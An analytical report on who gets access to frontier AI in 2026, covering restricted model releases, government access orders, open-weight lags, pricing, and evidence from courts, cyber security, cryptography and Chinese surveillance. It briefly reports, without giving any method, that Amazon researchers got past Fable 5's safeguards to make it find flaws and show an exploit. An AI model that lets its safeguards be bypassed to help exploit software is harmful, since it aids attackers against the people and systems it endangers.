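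Anthropic estimated from Claude usage in November 2025 that AI could add about 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. As a rough illustration, if rich countries gained the full point and poor countries half of it, after ten years AI would have raised output per worker by 10.5% in rich countries and 5.1% in poor ones, increasing the ratio between them by about 5%. A poor country that was otherwise growing 2 points a year faster than the rich ones would still be catching up, but more slowly.

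That estimate is based on AI models a year behind today's, used mostly as assistants. If AI agents and robots eventually replace most workers and poor countries stop catching up, as Trammell and Patel expect, the effect on the ratio could be many times larger.

### Using AI and building it

The World Bank distinguishes between adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. Each requires more money and skill than the one before. Microsoft's usage figures cover only adoption, where the gap between rich and poor countries is less than two to one. Most countries have no frontier models or supporting infrastructure of their own. A small number of companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres.

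According to Microsoft, the United States leads in both AI infrastructure and frontier models. China's DeepSeek still competed with leading American models, which suggests that a country can build strong AI without leading in infrastructure. But a developer with less computing power can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users at once, and those limits matter more as countries start running large numbers of AI agents.

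Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. If he is right, America's government should be more worried by the country's 21st place in AI use than reassured by its lead in infrastructure, and a country that builds no models could still gain a great deal. The World Bank points out that concentration has an advantage for such countries because they can customise models that others spent billions of dollars developing.

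A country whose hospitals and tax office run on a foreign AI service depends on a company, and perhaps a government, that it can't control. The World Bank therefore advises countries to make sure their systems work with several suppliers.

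## Who gets the strongest models, how early and at what price

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its own newest model to about 20 organisations at the government's request. The public could still use both companies' older models, but for five days couldn't get the newest from either, so using several suppliers, as the World Bank advises, would have helped only partly.

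Access to a frontier model can depend on a person's employer or passport as well as on price. Restricted release, which means offering a model only to selected organisations, gives those organisations a period in which they can do things that others can't. Developers have the longest head start, because they can use a model before they offer it to anyone.

### Project Glasswing

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 April that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not plan to make it generally available. It offered the model to eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations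 that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a warning from a draft announcement, leaked before the launch, that coming models would exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

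OpenAI soon did something similar. Çelebi (2026) reported at the end of April that the company was giving GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to "critical cyber defenders" first.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

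A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. When a request looks risky, for example because it involves hacking or dangerous biology, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic had written on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities. It avoided this problem by withholding most of those abilities from Fable 5 users, so the public got the model's general skills and only the partners got the rest.

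### The restrictions of June 2026

The order of 12 June covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter cited national security but gave no details.

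The cause was a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the order denied attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere and took a useful tool away from everyone else.

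American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for about 100 of them. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, along with staff and a share of its computing power to help test them.

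On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to "a small group of trusted partners". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the group at about 20 organisations and notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or types. The Next Web (2026) called it the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list, with officials reportedly approving each customer. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

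The White House denies that OpenAI needed approval. An official told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the release, that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. An executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing and sets up a voluntary arrangement. Under it, companies can give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI may not have felt very free to decide for itself.

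An informal list is also hard to check. The government has not published rules for getting onto this one, so a rejected company cannot argue that it met them. Outsiders cannot see whether the places went to hospitals and power grids or to well-connected firms, because the list's 20 or so organisations are unnamed.

### How long the head starts lasted

The table shows days from the announcement of each restricted release. The public versions of these models had stronger safeguards than the versions some partners used.

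| Capability | First group | Next group | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, 7 April | About 150 more organisations, 2 June | 56 days |
| General work with a Mythos-class model | About 50 partners, 7 April | The public, through Fable 5, 9 June | 63 days |
| Mythos-level cyber security work | About 50 partners, 7 April | Security professionals who qualify, 6 October | 182 days |
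| The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the suspension | About 100 American organisations, 26 June | The public, through Fable 5, 1 July | 5 days |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations, 26 June | The public, 9 July | 13 days |

Many Glasswing partners had a longer head start, because they had already been using Mythos Preview for "several weeks" when Anthropic announced it. If that means three weeks, they had access 84 days before the public, not the 63 days counted from the announcement.

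The 182 days may be too long, however. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and some teams may have got in through the earlier version. A competing model also reached the public sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its new models, 93 days after Glasswing began, although with safeguards against attacks. It reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but one competitor had already come close, at least on this test.

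Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was also unusually good at programming, so people outside the first group lacked more than a tool for finding flaws. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI models on real freelance projects, gives a rough idea of what users lost during the suspension. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects to a professional standard. Customers who had to go back to Opus 4.8 were using a model that completed about half as many, though both models failed at most of the projects.

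Whether a few weeks of early access matter depends on what the user is competing for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Glasswing's first partners had early access for nine weeks or more. Most of them aren't racing to build models, but some are competing to sell security products, and all face attackers who may need only a week to do harm.

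### Why restrict a model, and who benefits

A model that can find flaws helps both the people who want to repair them and those who want to exploit them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start on flaws that nobody has repaired yet. The security argument for restriction is that earlier access lets defenders repair some of those flaws first, which is why Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme as giving them "a head start".

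This argument also justifies choosing large organisations. When the Linux Foundation or Microsoft repairs a flaw, the repair protects people who will never have access to the model. Early access to a better marketing tool would not benefit outsiders in this way. The list of partners therefore includes organisations whose mistakes could hurt the most people, even though it looks like a list of the already powerful.

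But the benefit to others is limited by how quickly organisations can make repairs. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, not finding them. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the 200 or so organisations in the programme by June were one in a thousand. (Whether they used the time well is a question for the evidence from cyber security itself.)

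The objection is that incumbents gain advantages they don't have to share. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and smaller competitors had to improve theirs without the best tool for the job. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to customers who care a lot about security. Partners' staff also learned to use a Mythos-class model before anyone else. These advantages are plausible, but we can't tell from a list of who got access whether that access won any partner customers.

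The obligations that came with access were light, at least in the terms Anthropic announced:

- Partners would use the model for defensive security work.
- They would share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able".
- Anthropic, not the partners, would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose.

Those terms included no penalty for partners that didn't share what they learned and no duty to help smaller firms, although the contracts may have been stricter. A fairer bargain would require partners to give outsiders something in return for early access, such as free security checks for small companies that use their software.

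The financial support also went mostly to organisations that could have paid. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use, or $2 million each if the first 50 organisations had shared it equally. It gave $4 million to groups that maintain or secure open-source software, and maintainers could apply for access too. Without free use, they might not have had the model at all, whereas it can hardly have mattered to Apple or JPMorganChase.

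OpenAI objected to the government's list on similar grounds, although it had run its own restricted release in April. It argued that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners who need them. OpenAI loses sales when it can't release a model, but a restriction meant to help defenders does shut out every defender who isn't on the list.

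### What developers keep for themselves

A developer's own staff can usually keep using a model while the developer holds it back from customers. For weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic used it to search for flaws. The June 2026 order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Developers say these models already speed up their work. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing a report by Anthropic, says that AI writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Progress may not have increased as much, because some of that code may be unnecessary or need rewriting. But Anthropic also says AI is now speeding up its research enough to cross a threshold the company had set for itself (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model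 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and Google DeepMind attributes its latest Gemini model's improvement partly to using AI to improve AI.

This lead could compound, because a developer uses its best model to build a better one while customers and competitors are still waiting for the first. By contrast, a customer who gets a better bookkeeping tool doesn't usually end up with an even better one the next year as a result.

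Amodei proposes to slow this loop down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he called for laws that would include speed limits on AI improving AI. The accompanying changes at Anthropic affect different people:

- **A pause in general release.** Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improve. This makes outsiders wait.
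- **A 14-day wait.** After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models. This makes Anthropic's own researchers wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as an experiment.
- **A delay in training.** Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. This makes everyone wait, including Anthropic.

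The first two changes have opposite effects on Anthropic's lead over its customers. If Anthropic finished training a model on 1 January and released it on 1 April, its researchers would have it 90 days before the public without the 14-day wait, and 76 days before with it. But if the pause delays the release by more than two weeks, the lead grows overall, even though both changes are meant to make AI safer. During the 14-day wait, Anthropic can still use the model for other purposes, such as finding security problems in its own systems, where it says it has fixed more than 18,000.

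Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effects of these measures (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In their model, a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout a period of very fast progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a starting point, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay in training would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that what a developer does with a finished model matters more than a short delay in training the next one.

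David Karpf, a critic of Amodei's first essay on the subject, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The November changes partly answer him, since Anthropic loses sales by holding back new models. But Anthropic chose these limits, and nobody outside the company could stop it from dropping them.

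### How quickly open-weight models catch up

An open-weight model can permanently end a head start, because its developer can't take it back from people who have downloaded it. To estimate how far behind such models are, researchers check when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. If the best open model scores 60 today and the best closed model first scored 60 three months ago, the lag is three months.

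Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A government that relies on open-weight models but refuses to run Chinese ones is therefore nearly twice as far behind as one that accepts them. In cyber security, where outsiders were shut out the longest, the lag is longer for both. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

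Other estimates of the overall lag are slightly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the lag. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

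Estimates of how far open models trail depend on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. An old test that most models now pass will make a trailing model look closer than it is. But they conclude that recent open-weight models can do many of the programming jobs that earned Anthropic its revenue, which was not true of the DeepSeek model that caused excitement in January 2025.

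Public rankings also miss models that developers haven't released. If an open-weight model is three months behind the best public model, and that model is three months behind one its developer uses internally, the open-weight model is six months behind the real frontier. If the developer then stops releasing models for three months, open-weight models will appear to catch up even if its internal models keep improving at the same rate. Anthropic's pause could have this effect, so a shrinking lag in early 2027 would be weaker evidence of catching up than one in 2025.

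### Cheaper models and unequal budgets

Falling prices also shorten head starts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $30 today would cost about $16 in three months and $2.31 in a year.

The newest models are still expensive. The table lists launch prices and the cost of a hypothetical job that uses 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

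| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (after free credits) | $25 / $125 | $75 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $3.20 |

The number of tokens a model needs can affect the cost of a task as much as the price per token. OpenAI reported that Sol needed about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview to do about as well on ExploitBench. Work that takes $125 of output from Mythos Preview would then take about $10 of output from Sol. Competition had cut the cost of output for this work by more than 90% in under three months, though this is one test and OpenAI ran it.

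Cheap tokens don't remove differences in budget. At $30 a job, a firm that can spend $1,000 a month can run 33 jobs, and one that can spend $100,000 can run 3,333. When the price falls 13-fold, both can run 13 times as many jobs, but the richer firm can still run 100 times as many as the other. Newer models also offer more ways to spend. GPT-5.6 has a setting that makes Sol reason for longer and another that puts several agents on the same problem, so two customers with the same model can get answers of different quality.

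How much a bigger budget helps depends on the task. Suppose each job has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a program. The richer firm is almost certain to find it, while the poorer firm has a 28% chance. After the 13-fold fall in price, the poorer firm's chance rises to almost 99%, so cheaper AI nearly erases the richer firm's advantage on a problem of fixed difficulty. But if the richer firm is attacking and the poorer firm repairs the easy flaws, the remaining flaws take many more attempts to find, and the richer firm's bigger budget matters again.

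A shortage of computing power can limit access even for customers who are willing to pay. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy credits to use it. OpenAI planned to offer a much faster version of Sol, producing up to 750 tokens a second, but said only a limited number of customers would get it while the company added capacity. OpenAI also sells priority processing to customers with urgent work.

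When a developer can't meet demand for a model, it has to ration access by price, by waiting list or by choosing its customers. Large customers have an advantage when access is rationed by price, and probably also when the developer chooses, since they bring in more revenue and can sign longer contracts. But Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 applied to light and heavy subscribers alike, and OpenAI didn't say how it would choose customers for the fast version. The evidence that developers ration their best models is stronger than the evidence that they favour large customers when they do.

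### What a lag might be worth

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, offers a way to turn a lag into a difference in ability. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the doubling is steady, the leader's advantage is

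factor = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

| Lag | Factor | Follower's task length if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (the GPT-5.6 preview) | 1.1 | 25 hours |
| 63 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 3 months (open-weight models overall) | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6.5 months (open-weight models in cyber security) | 3.5 | 8 hours |

These figures are only illustrative. The lags come from tests other than METR's, and a model that is three months behind on a general benchmark may be more or less than three months behind on long tasks. Models also improve in jumps, so someone who misses one release may fall far behind in a day and then no further for weeks.

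The result also depends on how quickly the length of task that models can handle doubles. Mozilla calculates that its 4.4-month lag means closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, which fits its slower estimate of 5.5 months per doubling for closed models. With METR's 3.6 months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.3. Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But both trends are short, and developers of open models may find it easier to copy the leaders than to pass them.

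If the weaker model stays a fixed time behind the stronger one, the ratio between their abilities also stays the same, but the absolute gap grows. Suppose the stronger model can do tasks that would take a person 27 hours, and the weaker one can do 15-hour tasks. After one doubling, they can do 54-hour and 30-hour tasks, and the gap has grown from 12 hours to 24. A small firm whose hardest job would take a person two hours may not notice, because either model can do it. A hospital defending its computers against someone with the stronger model might notice if breaking in is a 40-hour job, because only the stronger model can do that.

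## Evidence from courts, cyber security and state power

AI can help a hospital defend its computers and help an attacker break in, without changing how often attacks succeed. So the useful evidence about a contest compares who won before AI with who wins now. Researchers have some evidence of this kind for American courts and for protest in China, but very little for cyber security.

### People without lawyers

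*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases had someone representing themselves. The share was still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, who brought about 39,000 cases without lawyers in 2025, twice the earlier average. The number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

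AI is a likely cause of the increase. The increase is concentrated in cases where most of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, and hardly appears in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged 1 of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those filed in early 2026.

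The number of self-represented cases in 2025 was 79% above its average for 2005 to 2022. Economic hardship may well have contributed. A sceptic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* points out that consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and that filings by people without lawyers grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, when AI can't have been the reason. But that increase, around the Great Recession, was much smaller than the recent one.

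These plaintiffs haven't started winning more often. The table shows how self-represented cases ended, among those that finished within 180 days.

| Result | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The sides settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Settlements still rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900 because people filed so many more cases. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got something they would otherwise have gone without, though the records don't include the terms.

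A stable average can also hide an improvement. Suppose 100 people sue without a lawyer and 20 of them settle. With AI, 24 of those 100 would settle, but AI also brings in 80 newcomers with weaker cases, of whom 12 settle. The settlement rate is still 20%, or 36 out of 180.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, avoids part of this problem by comparing complaints from the same period. He flags a complaint as probably AI-written if its sentences are unusually even in length, its vocabulary is varied and it uses many words typical of AI writing. The flagged complaints cited more law (a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4), but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Among cases that ended in a judgment for one side, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 3 out of 47 and other plaintiffs won 28 out of 333, a difference that could easily be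 due to chance.

This doesn't prove that AI made those complaints worse, because people whose cases no lawyer would take may rely on AI more. The measure also misses anyone who rewrote the AI's draft in their own words. It mostly catches people who copied the draft, which was more common among the less educated in the Argentine trial. Still, the finding fits what Colbert (2026) describes in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*. While working for a Minneapolis firm that represents defendants, Colbert noticed filings that looked more and more professional "while remaining legally unsound".

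Some AI errors bring penalties as well as dismissals. Lawyers at least have the training and databases to check citations, but in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. Shah and Levy plan to measure how often complaints contain invented citations, but haven't yet.

The people who gained access to court were not mainly the poorest. Plaintiffs who can't afford the $405 filing fee can ask the court to waive it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Applied to the average number of filings, those rates imply that cases with a waiver rose by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. But many of the plaintiffs were new to suing. People who hadn't appeared in the sample before filed 79% of the flagged complaints, compared with 70% of the others,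 so the surge isn't just a few habitual litigants filing more.

### Whether AI raises the floor or the ceiling in law

AI has clearly raised the minimum standard of legal writing and may have done the same for legal analysis. According to Frazier, Julian Nyarko of Stanford found that law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over those of other professors 75% of the time. If so, Maria and her taqueria could in principle get an answer as good as a professor's for the price of a subscription.

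Besides an answer, however, a case needs somebody who knows which question to ask, collects the evidence, meets the deadlines and negotiates. Lawyers seem to make a large difference here. Frazier cites a study in which having a lawyer reduced immigrants' chance of deportation by 35 percentage points, but no comparable figure exists for having a chatbot.

Large law firms are trying to get more out of AI. Frazier links to a May 2026 Reuters report that one of them, Kirkland, would spend $500 million developing its own AI platform. That is evidence of what the firm can afford and expects to gain, but not yet of whether its clients win more. If the platform mainly answers legal questions, a cheap public model may do nearly as well. The platform would be worth more if it drew on the firm's records of past cases, which opponents can't buy.

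The average number of entries in the court's record in the first 180 days of a case rose from 16.9 to 23.3 (38%) in self-represented cases, and from 18.2 to 22.5 (23%) in cases where both sides had lawyers. Shah and Levy worry about an arms race in which each side writes more and nobody gains. But their figures don't show that lawyers are responding to AI-assisted opponents, because they compare two groups of cases rather than the two sides of the same case.

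Cheap filings can also give a weak party some power even if it doesn't win, because the other side has to answer them. Shah and Levy suggest that federal agencies are especially exposed because suing now costs citizens less, while responding costs the agencies as much as before. Cohen-Sasson's figures support this only in part. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases, many of which are against public bodies, but it fell in immigration and Social Security cases. The courts can't easily keep up with more filings, because Congress fixes the number of federal judges and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. If this causes long delays, the delays will favour whichever side can wait longer.

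More than 90% of American lawsuits take place in state and local courts, where landlords evict tenants and lenders pursue debts. The federal figures are about people who chose to sue, so they can't show whether AI helps people being sued by somebody stronger.

### Finding software flaws and repairing them

Anthropic reported in June that the first 50 or so organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, an average of around 200 each. Many also used the model to write fixes and check new software before releasing it.

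Those are real gains for defenders, but repairs were already the bottleneck, and Anthropic's June update gave the number of flaws found but not the number repaired. Figures on how quickly large and small organisations installed the repairs would be even more useful, but they are also missing.

Small organisations probably benefited unevenly. A two-person business that rents its software from a cloud provider gets repairs automatically, but a clinic that runs old software on its own server has to notice each repair, test it and install it, often with no specialist on the staff. The clinic may be worse off for a while, because attackers can learn from a published repair that unrepaired copies have a flaw. Early access could therefore have protected some of the weakest users while making others easier targets.

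Less is known about attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter on the danger to hospitals, water plants and other essential services. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter warned that these organisations had only months to prepare and that AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible. This is a forecast, and many of the signatories sell AI or security products. Easier attacks would help weak attackers most, since a state's intelligence service already employs people with the skills. But strong attackers could run far more attempts at once, and nobody has published a comparison of how much each group has gained.

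The signatories, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), also hope that "the defenders' window" will let organisations repair weaknesses that have built up for years. But an organisation that repairs 95 of its 100 flaws can still lose to an attacker who finds one of the other five. To gain an advantage, defenders must keep finding flaws faster than attackers after both have the same models, and they need the staff to deal with what they find.

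Smaller organisations may depend on developers' decisions. In the same week as the letter, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They were testing models that the public can't use. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

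OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. Outsiders therefore can't examine the findings that matter to them, although they could examine the earlier ones.

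Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made it to America's National Security Agency (NSA).

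Everyone else had to act on official warnings that didn't quite agree. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that a separate notice that day, from the NSA alone, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. A trader who knew which algorithms were affected would have had an advantage that week, although there is no sign that anyone traded on such knowledge.

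The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics. The NSA has urged operators of national security systems to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Agencies in Britain and Australia and eight large technology companies have also urged a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Britain's target for the most urgent work is still 1 January 2031 (KBY Technologies, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*). An organisation that follows that timetable could finish three and a half years after the companies that found the weaknesses.

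Secrecy protects the public here, as long as no attacker makes the same discovery. It also leaves a few people at two companies and in some governments with knowledge that could be used to read other people's messages. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it has a possible use for this knowledge, but it is unknown whether the agency has used it. Access to the knowledge is very unequal, though outsiders cannot yet say whether anyone has used it to prevail over anyone else.

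The advantage may not last. Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, so a third could too, and the joint statement warns that American labs are not the only ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and state power predates today's chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition helped Chinese authorities suppress unrest, and whether their purchases helped the firms that made the technology.

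They used a database built from news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They combined this with 28,023 contracts, out of almost 3 million government contracts, in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They also collected records of the software that 7,837 such firms had registered and of 176 export deals. Chinese censors might have kept some unrest out of the news, but counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, were very similar.

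Beraja and colleagues first compared each prefecture (a local area within a province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to unrest.

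Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the spending. The economists therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets on a day of protests elsewhere in China, but it has no obvious effect on the police's software budget. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its exact size is doubtful because it depends on a random step in the calculation. When the economists repeated that step 100 times, the median estimate was 0.24.

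It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether the kind of weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. Each additional standard deviation of facial recognition purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. If such weather normally brought eight extra incidents, a prefecture with that much more AI would see six extra. The effect fell by at least half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

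AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks didn't reduce unrest, so the result doesn't just reflect modern, well-run places being calmer. But the main estimate only just passes the usual test for ruling out chance, and prefectures with more police AI may have differed in ways the economists couldn't measure. The evidence that unrest led to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduced unrest.

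The firms gained too. Beraja and colleagues followed firms from their first security contract in an area with above-average recent unrest. Within two years, they had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for ordinary businesses. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts didn't seem to suffer. One likely reason for the gain is that a contract can give a firm access to police records on a scale that no private customer could offer. One contract required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

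This advantage can compound. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, and the purchases make unrest less likely and improve the firms' products, so the police can then buy better ones. Beraja and colleagues show that AI added to the power of a state that was already strong, but they do not claim that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always depended on soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, leaders of the Soviet army and security services tried to seize power in Moscow, and the attempt collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

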